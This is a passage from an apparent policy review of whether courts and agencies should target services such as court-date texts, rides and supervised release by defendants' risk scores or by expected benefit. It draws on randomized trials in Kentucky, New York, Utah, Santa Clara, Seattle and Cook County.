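The model also forecast fairly well. Black and colleagues report that the people it selected drew 78 percent of the benefits available to them, compared with 67 percent for people picked at random. But when they split claimants into four bands by score, the effect of the program did not rise steadily with the score. It was largest for people who would otherwise have stayed on benefits for a moderate time and close to zero for those who would have used up their benefits, so the program seems to have done little for the people it meant to put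 first.

The lotteries covered only scores from 6 to 19, and earnings were the only outcome for which the researchers could rule out that the program worked equally well in all four bands. The finding about medium-length spells also assumes that the program didn't change how people ranked by length of spell, so that whoever would have had the longest spell without it still had the longest with it.

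Much of the effect came before anyone attended a workshop. Around the time the state's letter arrived, about 13 percent of the people selected for services stopped claiming, compared with 4 percent of those excused. Some of them could probably find work and preferred it to the workshops. Courts should be careful about copying the attendance requirement. A claimant who dislikes a compulsory class can leave the program by taking a job, but a defendant can only skip the class, and a judge may then count the absence against him.

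### Reminders for students in New York

A clear case of risk targeting going wrong comes from a trial of text messages and emails at the City University of New York. Students there must renew their federal aid application each year, and many miss the June priority deadline. In 2017 and 2018 the university and ideas42, a nonprofit that designs behavioral programs, randomly chose students to get extra reminders. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed the results for more than 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37 to 43 percent in the first year and from 38 to 50 percent in the second.

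Because the reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could also estimate what would have happened if the university had sent them to only half of the students, under any rule for choosing that half. Among the students a rule would have picked, they looked at those who had received reminders, and among the rest, at those who hadn't. They built each rule on nine tenths of the 2017 data and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out, so that a rule wouldn't look better just because it fit the data used to build it.

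| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | Under a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by machine learning | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students at highest risk of not filing worked less well than choosing students at random. A text message was unlikely to change these students' minds, and some had already dropped out. The reminders worked best on students who were already close to filing.

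The simpler model shows how this happens. Athey and colleagues predicted each student's chance of filing from the students who got no extra reminders, then assumed that reminders multiply everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. Under this assumption, the benefit is greatest for students with a middling chance of filing and shrinks towards both extremes. Similarly, suppose a court reminder halves the odds of missing a hearing. A 90 percent risk would fall to 82 percent, a 60 percent risk to 43 percent, and a 10 percent risk to 5 percent, which are reductions of 8, 17 and 5 percentage points.

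The same curve gives some reason for optimism about targeting court reminders by risk. Without reminders, 63 percent of the New York students failed to file on time, so the riskier half were mostly past the peak, where the benefit falls as risk rises. According to Dobbie and Yang, 17 percent of released felony defendants in large counties missed a court date. If court reminders work the way the student reminders did, most defendants are on the side of the curve where benefit rises with risk, and targeting by risk would do reasonably well. That assumption is very uncertain, because a defendant may stay away for fear of jail, while a student has no comparable reason not to file.

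Athey and colleagues also note that reminders are cheap and do not seem to have discouraged any students from filing. The university would therefore lose little by texting everyone. The choice of rule matters far more for expensive help such as drug treatment or housing.

### Why agencies can't simply switch to benefit

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalyzed five randomized trials: large grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average. But people with the same baseline risk varied widely in how much they benefited, so the risk ranking was an imprecise guide to who would benefit most. Similarly, Liu and colleagues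 found that the estimated effects of supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, differed by race among people with similar risk.

Sharma and Wilder then asked how much an agency would gain by targeting people by expected benefit. When they gave their model part of each person's outcome in advance, to imitate an agency with excellent data, targeting by benefit did much better than targeting by risk. It often still did much better after they deliberately biased the data by deleting many of the people who did best with treatment, along with people who did badly without it. But with only the data the trials had recorded, they mostly couldn't estimate who would benefit more.

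A court that has run one modest trial of a service probably knows whether the service works on average but little about whom it works for. Offering the service to the people at highest risk is then a defensible guess, and the court can check it by comparing the trial's effect among high scorers with its effect among everyone else. That comparison needs far fewer people than building a full model of who benefits.

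### The triage score and the Utah trial

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, proposed a way to include a decision's effect in the kind of score that judges already see. They used data from their own randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in four Utah counties. They studied cash bail, but the same reasoning would apply to a service.

In Utah, a judge makes the first bail decision online, from a file, without a hearing. The file holds the charges, a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest, and whatever criminal history the judge looks up. The researchers randomly assigned whether each defendant's file also included the PSA, which came with a recommendation from the older Decision Making Framework. They analyzed 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest in the study.

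Judges were much harsher than the framework recommended. When it recommended release without bail, judges who hadn't seen the recommendation set cash bail about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for judges who had. Defendants who got cash bail were later arrested more often than those who didn't, but this doesn't show whether bail did any good, because judges tend to set bail for people they expect to be arrested again.

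Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by what would happen under each decision.

| Type | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest |

An ordinary risk score does not distinguish the preventable from the hopeless, since both would be arrested if released, or the safe from the backlash type, since neither would be. Consider two groups of 100 people, each with a baseline risk of 40 percent. One has 30 preventable people, 10 hopeless and 60 safe, so setting cash bail for everyone would reduce arrests from 40 to 10. The other has 5 preventable people, 35 hopeless, 10 of the backlash type and 50 safe, so it would raise arrests from 40 to 45. A perfectly accurate risk score would be the same for both groups.

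A triage score would estimate how likely a defendant is to be each type and combine those probabilities with a loss for each outcome, a number for how bad it is. The choice of losses determines whether the score targets by risk or by benefit. Suppose an arrest after release has a loss of 1 and bail itself has a loss of 0.2, for the harm to the defendant and the public expense. Some defendants have a 40 percent chance of arrest if released and a 35 percent chance with bail. If the court assigns no loss to an arrest after bail, the expected loss is 0.40 for release and 0.20 for bail, so bail looks better. If the court assigns that arrest the full loss of 1, the expected loss for bail is 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55, and release is better. Targeting by baseline risk alone is equivalent to assigning no loss to arrests after bail. Counting both arrests equally targets by benefit, and it justifies bail only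 when bail lowers the risk of arrest by more than 20 percentage points.

The framework can also include regret, an extra cost when a judge sets bail for someone who would have been fine without it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with only two possible decisions and two outcomes, an ordinary set of costs can always reproduce the same choices. Regret matters only when the judge has more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

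When the researchers applied their methods to Utah, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on the costs they assumed. Judges who saw the PSA were more lenient, so it came out ahead more often as the assumed cost of bail rose. For missed court dates, under some of the costs they tried, the best policy used much less cash bail once they counted misses that happened after bail.

The trial randomized only whether judges received the PSA. Judges still decided who got bail, so the estimates of bail's effects assume that the data include everything the judges based their decisions on. The researchers had the full files and used a language model to turn the officers' accounts into data they could adjust for. This makes the assumption more believable than it usually is, though a judge might still remember a defendant from last year. The researchers did not build a triage score for any court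 to use. Building one would be hard because no one can see the same person both with and without bail. Even a large trial therefore shows only how many more preventable cases there are than backlash cases, and the number of each has to come from assumptions.

"Hopeless" is an unfortunate label when scores are used to provide help, because it means only that one particular decision makes no difference. A man who would miss court despite cash bail may well come if somebody drives him. A judge who read the label as a fact about the man could use it as a reason to lock him up, as Laufer feared.

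### Need as a reason of its own

So far the aim has been to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, but many people would reject that aim, at least for some services. Liu and colleagues quote guidance that pretrial agencies should direct limited resources to "people assessed as the least likely to succeed". They think there can be strong moral reasons for this, as long as officials state them openly and don't present them as reasons of efficiency.

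One argument for helping the highest-risk people first is that they are already worse off, and a decent institution starts with the worst off. In the uneven example above, this means preventing 2 missed hearings when the same calls could have prevented 10. A court that makes this choice values each missed hearing it prevents in the high-risk group more than five times as much as one it could have prevented elsewhere. It might have grounds for valuing these more, since a judge may jail a man with a long record for an absence that would only get a first-time defendant a new date. But the estimate of benefit should include that difference in harm, and it would if the office counted days in jail avoided instead of hearings.

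A better argument is that agencies measure benefit too narrowly. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026), a study of Dibao, China's main cash assistance program, contrasts helping the poorest households with helping those most likely to climb out of poverty. A very poor family may have to spend the money on food and still be poor a year later. Measured by exits from poverty, the transfer achieved nothing, even though it fed the family. Similarly, a homeless defendant might get a bed and a doctor through an outreach worker and still miss his hearing.

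Measures of success can also lead staff to pass over the people most in need, even if no one intends it. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a mathematical study of caseworkers' choices, gives the example of homelessness services, where the official rule is to serve the most vulnerable first but evaluators look at how many households stay housed. This gives caseworkers a reason to pick people who are likely to stay housed.

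The evidence against giving need absolute priority is fairly strong where researchers have been able to measure both need and benefit. In a Kenyan cash transfer program, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, found that choosing recipients only by deprivation was unattractive unless the planner cared extremely strongly about redistribution. Sharma and Wilder tried giving more weight to gains for people at higher risk, and targeting by benefit still usually did better when they could estimate effects well. Such weights are a sensible compromise because they let an agency favor people who are worse off without ignoring whether the help works. Athey and colleagues suggest the same compromise for students. They also point out that knowing which students the reminders fail could help the university design something better for them.

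Courts also face the difficulty that a risk score doesn't measure need. On the PSA, a homeless man of 50 with no record gets the lowest possible scores, while a 22-year-old with a car, a job and two missed hearings gets much higher ones. An agency that wants to put the neediest first has to ask people about their housing, health and money.

The choice also depends on who the bad outcome harms. A defendant who forgets a hearing bears most of the harm himself, through a warrant and perhaps a night in jail, so there is a case for protecting the worst-off defendants first. But much of the harm from a violent crime falls on the victim, who gains nothing when the court gives its program places to the neediest defendants if it could have prevented more assaults by helping others.

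## Court date reminders in New York and Santa Clara

### From a missed hearing to jail

When a defendant misses a hearing, the judge can excuse the absence, for instance because of illness, but often issues a bench warrant. Police rarely go looking for the person. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Santa Clara County, California, an officer usually finds the warrant later, after stopping the person for something unrelated, such as a traffic violation, and makes an arrest. At a hearing on the warrant, a judge either releases the person again or orders jail until the person posts bail or the case ends. About half of the public defender's clients who got warrants between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years of the missed date. In a check of 19 clients whom judges had just sent to jail, 16 were still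 there two to four days later.

A warrant can harm people even if they are never arrested. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) cites research showing that people with open warrants tend to avoid hospitals and regular jobs, and are less likely to call the police even when they are victims of crime. In New York City, about two thirds of people who answer a summons for a minor offense have the case dismissed, so many of the warrants come from cases that would have ended with no penalty.

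Missing court does not lead to jail everywhere, though. Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, ran a randomized trial of text reminders in a court that hears traffic, municipal and misdemeanor cases. Random assignment let them estimate the effect of missing court. In cases where a missed date triggers a warrant, they found no increase in new cases or jail bookings. People cleared their warrants through a court procedure that let them choose when to come in. In minor traffic cases, where absence means automatic conviction, people who missed court paid about $80 more in fines and fees, an increase of 60 percent. The benefit of a reminder therefore depends partly on how the court treats absence, and a court could prevent some of the same harm by making warrants easy to clear.

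### The summons form and the text messages in New York

New York police issue criminal summonses, tickets that order people to court, for offenses such as disorderly conduct or carrying an open container of alcohol. In 2015 about 100,000 people, or 40 percent, missed their court date. The ticket's design may have contributed. It gave the court date at the bottom, below details such as the defendant's height and hair color, and mentioned only on the back that missing court could lead to a warrant.

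Fishbane and colleagues worked with the city to redesign the form. They moved the date and place to the top, retitled it "Criminal Court Appearance Ticket", and put a bold warning about the warrant on the front. Officers began using the new form at different times in 2016, mostly when their old pads ran out, so the researchers could compare people who got one of an officer's last old forms with people who got one of the same officer's first new ones. The two groups had similar offenses and records of missing court. In data covering 323,922 summonses, the new form reduced missed court dates by 13 percent, or 6.2 percentage points from a base of 47 percent.

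To test whether the new form worked by informing people, the researchers asked 725 New York residents online to imagine receiving one of the two versions. After a short word puzzle, 38 percent of those shown the new form could pick out the court date, compared with 19 percent of those shown the old one.

The second study was a randomized trial with the 23,243 people who had given police a cell phone number. One group got no messages. The others got three texts, sent seven days, three days and one day before the hearing, with different wording.

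| Texts | What they contained | Missed court | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.9% | – |
| Plan-making | Date and place, with prompts to set an alarm and look up directions | 31.9% | 6.0 points |
| Consequences | Date and place, with a warning about the warrant | 29.0% | 8.9 points |
| Combination | Some of each | 28.0% | 9.9 points |

On average, the texts reduced missed dates by 8 points, or 21 percent. The combination did best, but its one-point lead over the consequences messages is too small to mean much. The plan-making texts, which never mentioned a warrant, worked less well. This suggests that some people miss court because they don't know what will happen if they do.

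The texts had a larger effect per person than the form, but the form prevented many more warrants because everyone with a summons got one, while only 11 percent had given police a phone number. J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, estimates that the form prevented roughly 17,000 warrants a year and the best texts 3,700. People in neighborhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to have given a number. Fishbane and colleagues could not tell whether officers asked for numbers less often there or residents trusted them less. The city has since adopted both the form and the texts.

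### Why the public prefers penalties

Reminders are an obvious idea, and Fishbane and colleagues wondered why so few courts used them. In one online experiment, 301 people read about someone who failed to do something required, such as paying a bill, keeping a doctor's appointment or going to court. They rated missing court as slightly more deliberate than the other failures (5.2 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). They differed more on what should be done, with 65 percent choosing reminders or clearer paperwork over a stiffer penalty for the other failures, but only 43 percent for missing court.

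In another experiment, 304 people read about missed court dates in New York. Of those who first wrote down a reason someone might miss court by accident, 82 percent chose reminders or clearer forms. The figure was 61 percent among people who wrote down a reason for skipping court on purpose and 63 percent among people who wrote nothing. The researchers concluded that people assume absence is deliberate unless something makes them think otherwise.

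Fishbane and colleagues gave the same exercise to 145 criminal justice professionals, more than half of them prosecutors. Whatever the professionals had been asked to write, 89 percent preferred reminders or clearer forms. The researchers take this to mean that professionals see missed dates as less intentional than the public does. The professionals volunteered through email lists, so they may have been unusually keen on reform. If they are typical, though, support for harsh penalties comes more from voters and the elected officials who answer to them than from people who work in the courts.

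### The Santa Clara trial

The New York summonses were for minor offenses, and most people who got them were never in custody. In Santa Clara, more than a third of the people in the trial faced felony charges, and everyone in it had a public defender, who might be expected to remind them of court dates. In 2022 and 2023, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients to get automated text reminders or none. The texts went out on the same three days before court as in New York, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese, and asked clients to reply "yes" to confirm.

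| Outcome | No texts | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Any warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jail because of a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result for jail is the most important, because earlier trials had not shown that reminders keep anyone out of jail. The researchers counted only people whom a judge jailed at a warrant hearing with no new charges, so the difference comes from missed dates alone. The estimate is fairly uncertain, since the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. The estimate may also be a little low, because some clients in the comparison group began getting reminders partway through.

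The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. By the middle estimate, the office had to text about 71 people to keep one out of jail, at a cost of $43. Even if the effect were at the bottom of the estimated range, keeping one person out of jail would cost about $300.

### Trials with weaker results

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list the earlier randomized trials of automated reminders, several of which had less encouraging results. They include trials by Chivers and Barnes (2018), Owens and Sloan (2023), and Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Dierks (2018), the last published as *Assessing the Effects of Court Date Notifications within Pretrial Case Processing*. The last column of the table below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the texts had no effect.

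| Trial | People | Missed court or got a warrant without texts | Change with texts | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 points | Under 1% |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | 5,709 | 12.1% | −2.5 points | Under 1% |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points | 7% |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 points | 8% |
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points | 51% |

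People who got reminders missed court more often in only one of these trials, which was also the smallest. If its two groups were the same size, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which is too wide a range to show whether the reminders helped. The trial by Lowenkamp and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it was large. They saw no "palpable effect" from calls or texts, although a statistical risk classification did predict who would miss court. Together, the trials suggest that reminders usually help, by an amount that varies a good deal from court to court.

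Reminders from a live person can work too. *The Benefits of Live Court Date Reminder Phone Calls During Pretrial Case Processing* (Ferri 2022) reports a randomized trial in which calls reduced missed court dates by 37 percent. But staff time costs much more than a text, and contact with staff doesn't always help. Emanuel and Ho let some defendants text back and forth with court staff, and those defendants did about as well as those who got only automated messages.

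### Rides and other practical help

A text can't help someone who knows the date but has no way of getting to court. Brough, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?*, gave transit cards to public defender clients leaving jail in Seattle. Staff handed out the cards on randomly chosen days. The first cards held $15, which half of the recipients used up within 22 days. The next hearing was on average 27 days away, so the researchers switched to passes for two to three months of free travel.

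The pandemic stopped the trial at 468 people, short of the planned 4,000. Among people who got either kind of card, 47 percent missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42 percent of people who got none. In the comparison for the long pass alone, 49 percent missed the hearing with or without the pass. The trial was too small to rule out that the long pass reduced missed hearings by as much as 15 percentage points. But it found no reduction, even though people with the pass rode more often than other low-income riders on the same transit system.

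Brough and colleagues estimate that the cards cost about $50 a person and, even on the most optimistic reading of the data, at least $900 for each missed hearing prevented. They compare this with $454, which they describe as the cost of a missed hearing in staff time. In Fishbane and colleagues' paper, however, $454 is the cost of an arrest, and a warrant alone costs only $21. The cards therefore look even worse as a way for courts to save money.

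A bus pass is a weak test of transportation help, because the recipient still has to plan the trip and catch the bus. In *Ride Sharing App FTA Study*, Greiner and Stubenberg (2020) registered a pilot trial of free rideshare trips to two Massachusetts courthouses. The public defender's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, already offers rides through a service called Client Ride. The service has expanded to cover felony defendants and other court-related appointments, according to *Hennepin County, MN*, a page from the Safety and Justice Challenge, an initiative to reduce jail populations.

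Other places combine reminders with social services. The public defender in Tulsa, Oklahoma, connects clients by two-way text to a case manager, who can help with transportation and other basic needs (Safety and Justice Challenge, *Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance*, 2021). At the end of 2025, Alameda County, California, had contracts with seven providers for services such as sober housing, outpatient treatment and employment support (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, *Alameda County's Pretrial Resource Centers*). These services may well help, but it is hard to tell how much without a comparison group.

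### Whether reminders work better for people at high risk

The New York and Santa Clara researchers compared the effects of reminders by type of offense and, in New York, by neighborhood. Offense type and neighborhood are only rough substitutes for a defendant's predicted risk of missing court.

In New York the texts had the same effect for offenses of different severity, but they reduced missed court dates by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighborhoods and by 6.4 points among everyone else. People from the poorest neighborhoods also missed court more often, so those at higher risk seem to have benefited more. That is the opposite of what happened with the student aid reminders at the City University of New York. But the comparison between neighborhoods was exploratory, and it used the wealth of a person's neighborhood, not of the person.

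In Santa Clara, texts had similar effects on warrants among felony and misdemeanor clients. This is weak evidence on whether the effect varies with risk, because felony clients in the comparison group were no more likely than misdemeanor clients to get a warrant at their first court date, though they were more likely to go to jail for one. The strongest predictor of a warrant was the share of a client's past hearings that had ended in one, so splitting the results by that share would be a better test.

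There is also reason to expect the highest-risk people to benefit less. Clients whose phone records the office had not updated for years were more likely to get a warrant, and a text is also least likely to reach them. About a third of the office's clients with upcoming hearings had no cell phone number on file. For them, a letter or a lawyer who asks for a new number may be more useful.

### When a score is worth using

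A court could use the Public Safety Assessment's failure-to-appear score to decide whom to text first, but whether the score is worth using depends on how much the help costs.

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants: 100 with a 40 percent chance of getting a warrant, 400 with a 15 percent chance and 500 with a 3 percent chance. That makes an expected 115 warrants, close to the Santa Clara rate. If each warrant costs $21 in staff time and half of them lead to a $454 arrest, the average warrant costs the court about $250. The table compares a 60-cent text that prevents a fifth of warrants with a $40 ride that prevents all of them.

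| Group | Cost of texts | Savings from texts | Cost of rides | Savings from rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 40% risk | $60 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| 400 at 15% risk | $240 | $3,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 |
| 500 at 3% risk | $300 | $750 | $20,000 | $3,750 |

The texts save money in every risk group. If the court used a score to skip the low-risk people, it would save $300 on texts and spend $750 more on warrants. Rides save money only in the high-risk group. Giving them to everyone would cost the court a net $11,250, while giving them only to the riskiest 100 people would save $6,000, so the score is valuable for deciding who gets a ride.

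The same arithmetic gives the range of prices at which a score is useful. If a service prevents a fifth of warrants, it saves $1.50 per person in the low-risk group and $20 in the high-risk group. Below $1.50 a person, the court should offer it to everyone, and above $20, to no one. Between those prices, the court should offer it only to the high-risk group, so it needs to know who is in that group. The Seattle transit cards, at about $50, would be too expensive to give to anyone. These figures leave out jail costs and the defendant's losses, which would raise both limits. At $1,000 a warrant, the range would be $6 to $80, and the cards would be worth giving to the high-risk group if they worked as well as a text reminder, but the Seattle results give little reason to think they do.

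Computing a risk score may also cost money. A court that already scores people booked into jail can reuse those scores for free. For a New York summons, someone would have to search the person's record to decide whether to send three texts, which together cost less than three cents.

Longer rides cost more, which the example ignores. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) simulated a ride program using 22,283 cases from the Santa Clara public defender. In the simulation, rides cost $5 a mile and everyone who got one came to court, so targeting by benefit was the same as targeting by risk. To get the most appearances for its money, the office would favor people who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away, so with a budget of $80,000 the office would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The researchers also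 polled 136 Americans about a similar case, in which Black residents lived farther from the court than white residents. Most would accept somewhat fewer appearances to give Black clients more rides. An office that texts everyone doesn't face this choice, because a text costs the same at any distance.

Replies to the texts may also help an office decide who needs more than a text. In Santa Clara, 51 percent of clients in the reminder group confirmed that they would attend, and 2.9 percent of them got a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8 percent of those who did not confirm. Clients who did not confirm therefore accounted for about 85 percent of the group's warrants at that date. Replying may not make anyone more likely to come, since people who already intend to come are probably more likely to reply. The office can still use the replies to choose whom to phone the day before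 the hearing. But it would need a trial to learn whether a call brings those people to court, and some of them will have changed their numbers.

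## Supervised release in Cook County and New York City

Under supervised release, a judge lets a defendant go home before trial on condition that he checks in with staff, wears a monitor or attends a program. If he doesn't, the judge can respond with bail or a warrant, whereas a defendant who ignores a text message from the court has broken no rule. Courts often use risk scores to help decide who gets supervised release, which can mean help, control or both.

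### One name for two programs

Liu and colleagues point out that "supervised release" refers to very different programs. They describe supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, as electronic monitoring, in which a device tracks a defendant's location. Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022) concludes that monitoring has no effect on missed court dates and costs about 2.5 times as much as ordinary intensive supervision, with roughly the same outcomes.

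In New York City, three nonprofit organizations have run supervised release since 2016, after smaller pilots that began in Queens in 2009. *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom 2020) evaluated the program for the research organization MDRC. Social workers and counselors met or phoned defendants on a fixed schedule, reminded them of court dates, and offered referrals to job programs, drug treatment or housing. Defendants had to attend the check-ins, but the services were voluntary. From 2017 the organizations also had money for food and for clothes to wear to court.

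Participants received less help than this description suggests. Staff referred only 26 percent of them to a new service, and 3 percent to housing. The 26 percent figure somewhat understates the help because it excludes people whom staff reconnected with services they had used before. In late 2016, case managers in Brooklyn had about 70 clients each, though the city had planned for 40 to 50.

The two places also used risk scores in opposite ways. In Cook County, a higher score led to a recommendation of more supervision, or of jail if the score was high enough. New York used a score to keep the highest-risk people out of the program.

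### How Cook County's table worked

Cook County adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2015. According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, the county's jail was then the largest in the country, and 90 percent of the people in it were awaiting trial. A table that took effect in March 2016 turned each defendant's scores for missing court and for new arrest into a recommendation. The recommendation was release without conditions for the lowest scores, increasing levels of supervision for middle scores, and detention for the highest. Under current PSA guidance, courts should leave detention out of these recommendations.

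The version that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) wrote for Arizona adds the two scores together. A total of 2 to 5 means release on the defendant's own recognizance, which is a promise to return with no other conditions, and a total of 6 to 8 means release with conditions. The 22-year-old Arizona defendant, with a 4 for missing court and a 5 for new arrest, has a total of 9, which puts him in the strictest category, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended".

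Without last year's missed hearing, he would have had a 3 and a 4, totaling 7. The 30-year-old with no record, whom police arrested on a warrant after he forgot a hearing, has a 4 and a 3, also totaling 7. Because the table uses the sum of the scores, it would give both men the same recommendation, although one is more likely to miss court and the other to be arrested again.

Liu and colleagues write Cook County's table as a rule. The table recommends supervision when

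E[Y_FTA(0) + Y_NCA(0) | X] > t.

Here Y_FTA is a missed court date, Y_NCA is a new arrest, and t is the cutoff. As before, (0) marks the outcome without the service and X the recorded facts. This is targeting by risk, which assumes that supervision most helps the people at highest risk. County officials don't seem to have checked this assumption before adopting the table. Zhou (2023) reports in *Mind the Gap* that nobody is known to have used data to find the best cutoffs.

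### The reanalysis of Cook County's data

Zhou used public records that the county's chief judge had released. The records list each defendant's age, main charge and PSA scores, the table's recommendation, the judge's decision, and whether the defendant missed court. Zhou analyzed only released defendants and compared those under any level of supervision with those under none, so the results concern supervision in general and don't test electronic monitoring specifically.

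Liu, Zhou and colleagues used the same county's data to study who benefited from supervision. To account for judges' reasons for ordering it, they weighted people so that the supervised and unsupervised groups were similar on the recorded facts, and combined this with a model that predicts missed court dates. They then estimated the effect of supervision separately by race and by risk of missing court.

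Supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more among higher-risk people, which gives the table's assumption some support. But the effect varied considerably by race, and on average it was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants.

Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that supervising 100 people in each group would prevent the following numbers of missed court dates.

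| Group of 100 | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 5 | 1 |
| Higher risk | 7 | 3 |

Within each race, higher-risk people benefit more. If the county has 200 places and gives them to everyone at higher risk, it prevents 10 missed court dates. If it instead gives them to the people who benefit most, it prevents 12, and every place goes to a white defendant.

Whether targeting supervision by benefit would be fair depends on what the supervision involves. If it means a monitor and a curfew, Black defendants are better off without it, and targeting by benefit would reduce a racial disparity that worries reformers. But the same rule would leave Black defendants without help if supervision means a counselor and a referral to a job program. A finding from one city's program therefore isn't enough to decide who should get a place in another's.

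Liu and colleagues warn that their estimates are "not sufficient for making sharp policy prescriptions", which would take a closer study of why the effects vary. Racial groups might differ in age or charges, for example. The estimates adjust for age, charge and scores, but not for what a judge noticed in the courtroom. The outcome was missed court dates, so the estimates don't show whether supervision prevents more new arrests among high-risk people, although the table also used the risk of new arrest.

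Zhou also looked for a better table. The existing one recommended the stricter levels of supervision for about 18 percent of people. Zhou kept that share, counted one missed court date as being as bad as supervising five people, and searched for the combinations of scores that should lead to the stricter recommendation. Everyone with the same scores had received the same recommendation, so the data don't show how judges would respond to a different one. Zhou therefore assumed that judges respond similarly to people with similar scores, and took the worst case consistent with that assumption. Even in the worst case, the new table would cut the gap between groups in the share supervised from 5.7 percentage points to 2.5, although the search didn't aim to reduce it. Zhou got a similar result after allowing for a limited amount of unrecorded information in judges' decisions.

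This result suggests that poorly chosen cutoffs can add to disparities without improving court attendance, which is useful for a county that wants to keep a simple table. But it depends on the assumption that judges would keep following the table about as often as before.

### New York's cutoff

Staff of the New York nonprofits scored defendants from −16 to 18 on a scale built for the program. The scale estimated the risk of a new felony arrest before trial using eight facts, including age, past arrests and convictions, open cases, and whether the person had a job or was in school. Defendants were ineligible if they scored 5 or more or if their case involved a violent felony or alleged domestic violence. Judges usually learned only whether a defendant was eligible.

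Defense lawyers kept many low-risk people out of supervised release. Staff generally screened a defendant only with the lawyer's permission, and lawyers often withheld it when they expected the judge to release their client without conditions. Between May 2017 and January 2019, about 207,000 cases had eligible charges, and staff screened fewer than 10 percent of them.

The program therefore served mostly people at moderate risk. That group might also benefit most from supervision, as with the unemployed workers in Kentucky, but the city chose it for a different reason. It wanted people for whom a judge would otherwise set bail but would be willing to try something else. Identifying them requires predicting what the judge will do, and neither a defendant's baseline risk nor his benefit from counseling is enough to predict that.

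The cutoff let the MDRC researchers measure the program's effects. People who scored 4 could enter and people who scored 5 could not, though the two groups were otherwise nearly alike. Skemer and colleagues compared people on either side of the cutoff, using data on 10,347 defendants whom staff had screened, so they could attribute differences in outcomes to the program. Many eligible people never enrolled, so the researchers scaled up the differences to estimate the effect of enrolling. For example, suppose judges set bail for 50 percent of people just above the cutoff and 30 percent of people just below it, and half of those below it enrolled. The 20-point difference comes from the half who enrolled, so enrolling cut their chance of bail by 40 points.

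The researchers found that enrollment sharply reduced both money bail and jail before trial. Participants had about twice as long to miss a hearing, because their cases took longer to finish and they spent less of that time in jail, but they were not significantly more likely to get a warrant for missing one. Over nine months they had no more new arrests than the comparison group. Judges and prosecutors dismissed more of their cases, probably because people at home have less reason to plead guilty quickly.

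This is good evidence that the city could jail fewer moderate-risk people without increasing warrants or arrests. It is much weaker evidence that counseling and check-ins help, because the comparison group got a mixture of bail, jail and release without conditions. Participants might have done equally well with only a text message. The estimates also apply only to people near the cutoff, the riskiest people the program accepted.

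New York City has since dropped the restrictions. It raised the cutoff from 5 to 9 in June 2019. In January 2020, when the state ended bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, everyone became eligible whatever their score or charge, which removed the cutoff that had made the evaluation possible. *Is Bail Reform's Next Frontier Like NYC's Decade-Old System*, a news summary from NCJA, later reported more than 8,500 people on supervised release.

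### The least restrictive conditions

Most American bail laws require courts to use the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure defendants return to court and stay out of trouble. Skemer and Brennan (2024) applied this standard in *Comparing Pretrial Supervision Modes*, a randomized trial of 854 people on supervised release in Queens. In 2022 they assigned 444 people to check in remotely, mostly by phone, and 410 to a mix of phone calls and visits. People in both groups had about 14 contacts with staff over six months.

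Because the law favors the lighter condition, the researchers only needed to show that phone calls didn't produce meaningfully worse results than visits.

| Over six months | Phone | Phone and visits |
|---|---|---|
| No warrant | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| No new felony charge | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Reported to the court for missing a check-in | 34.4% | 41.5% |

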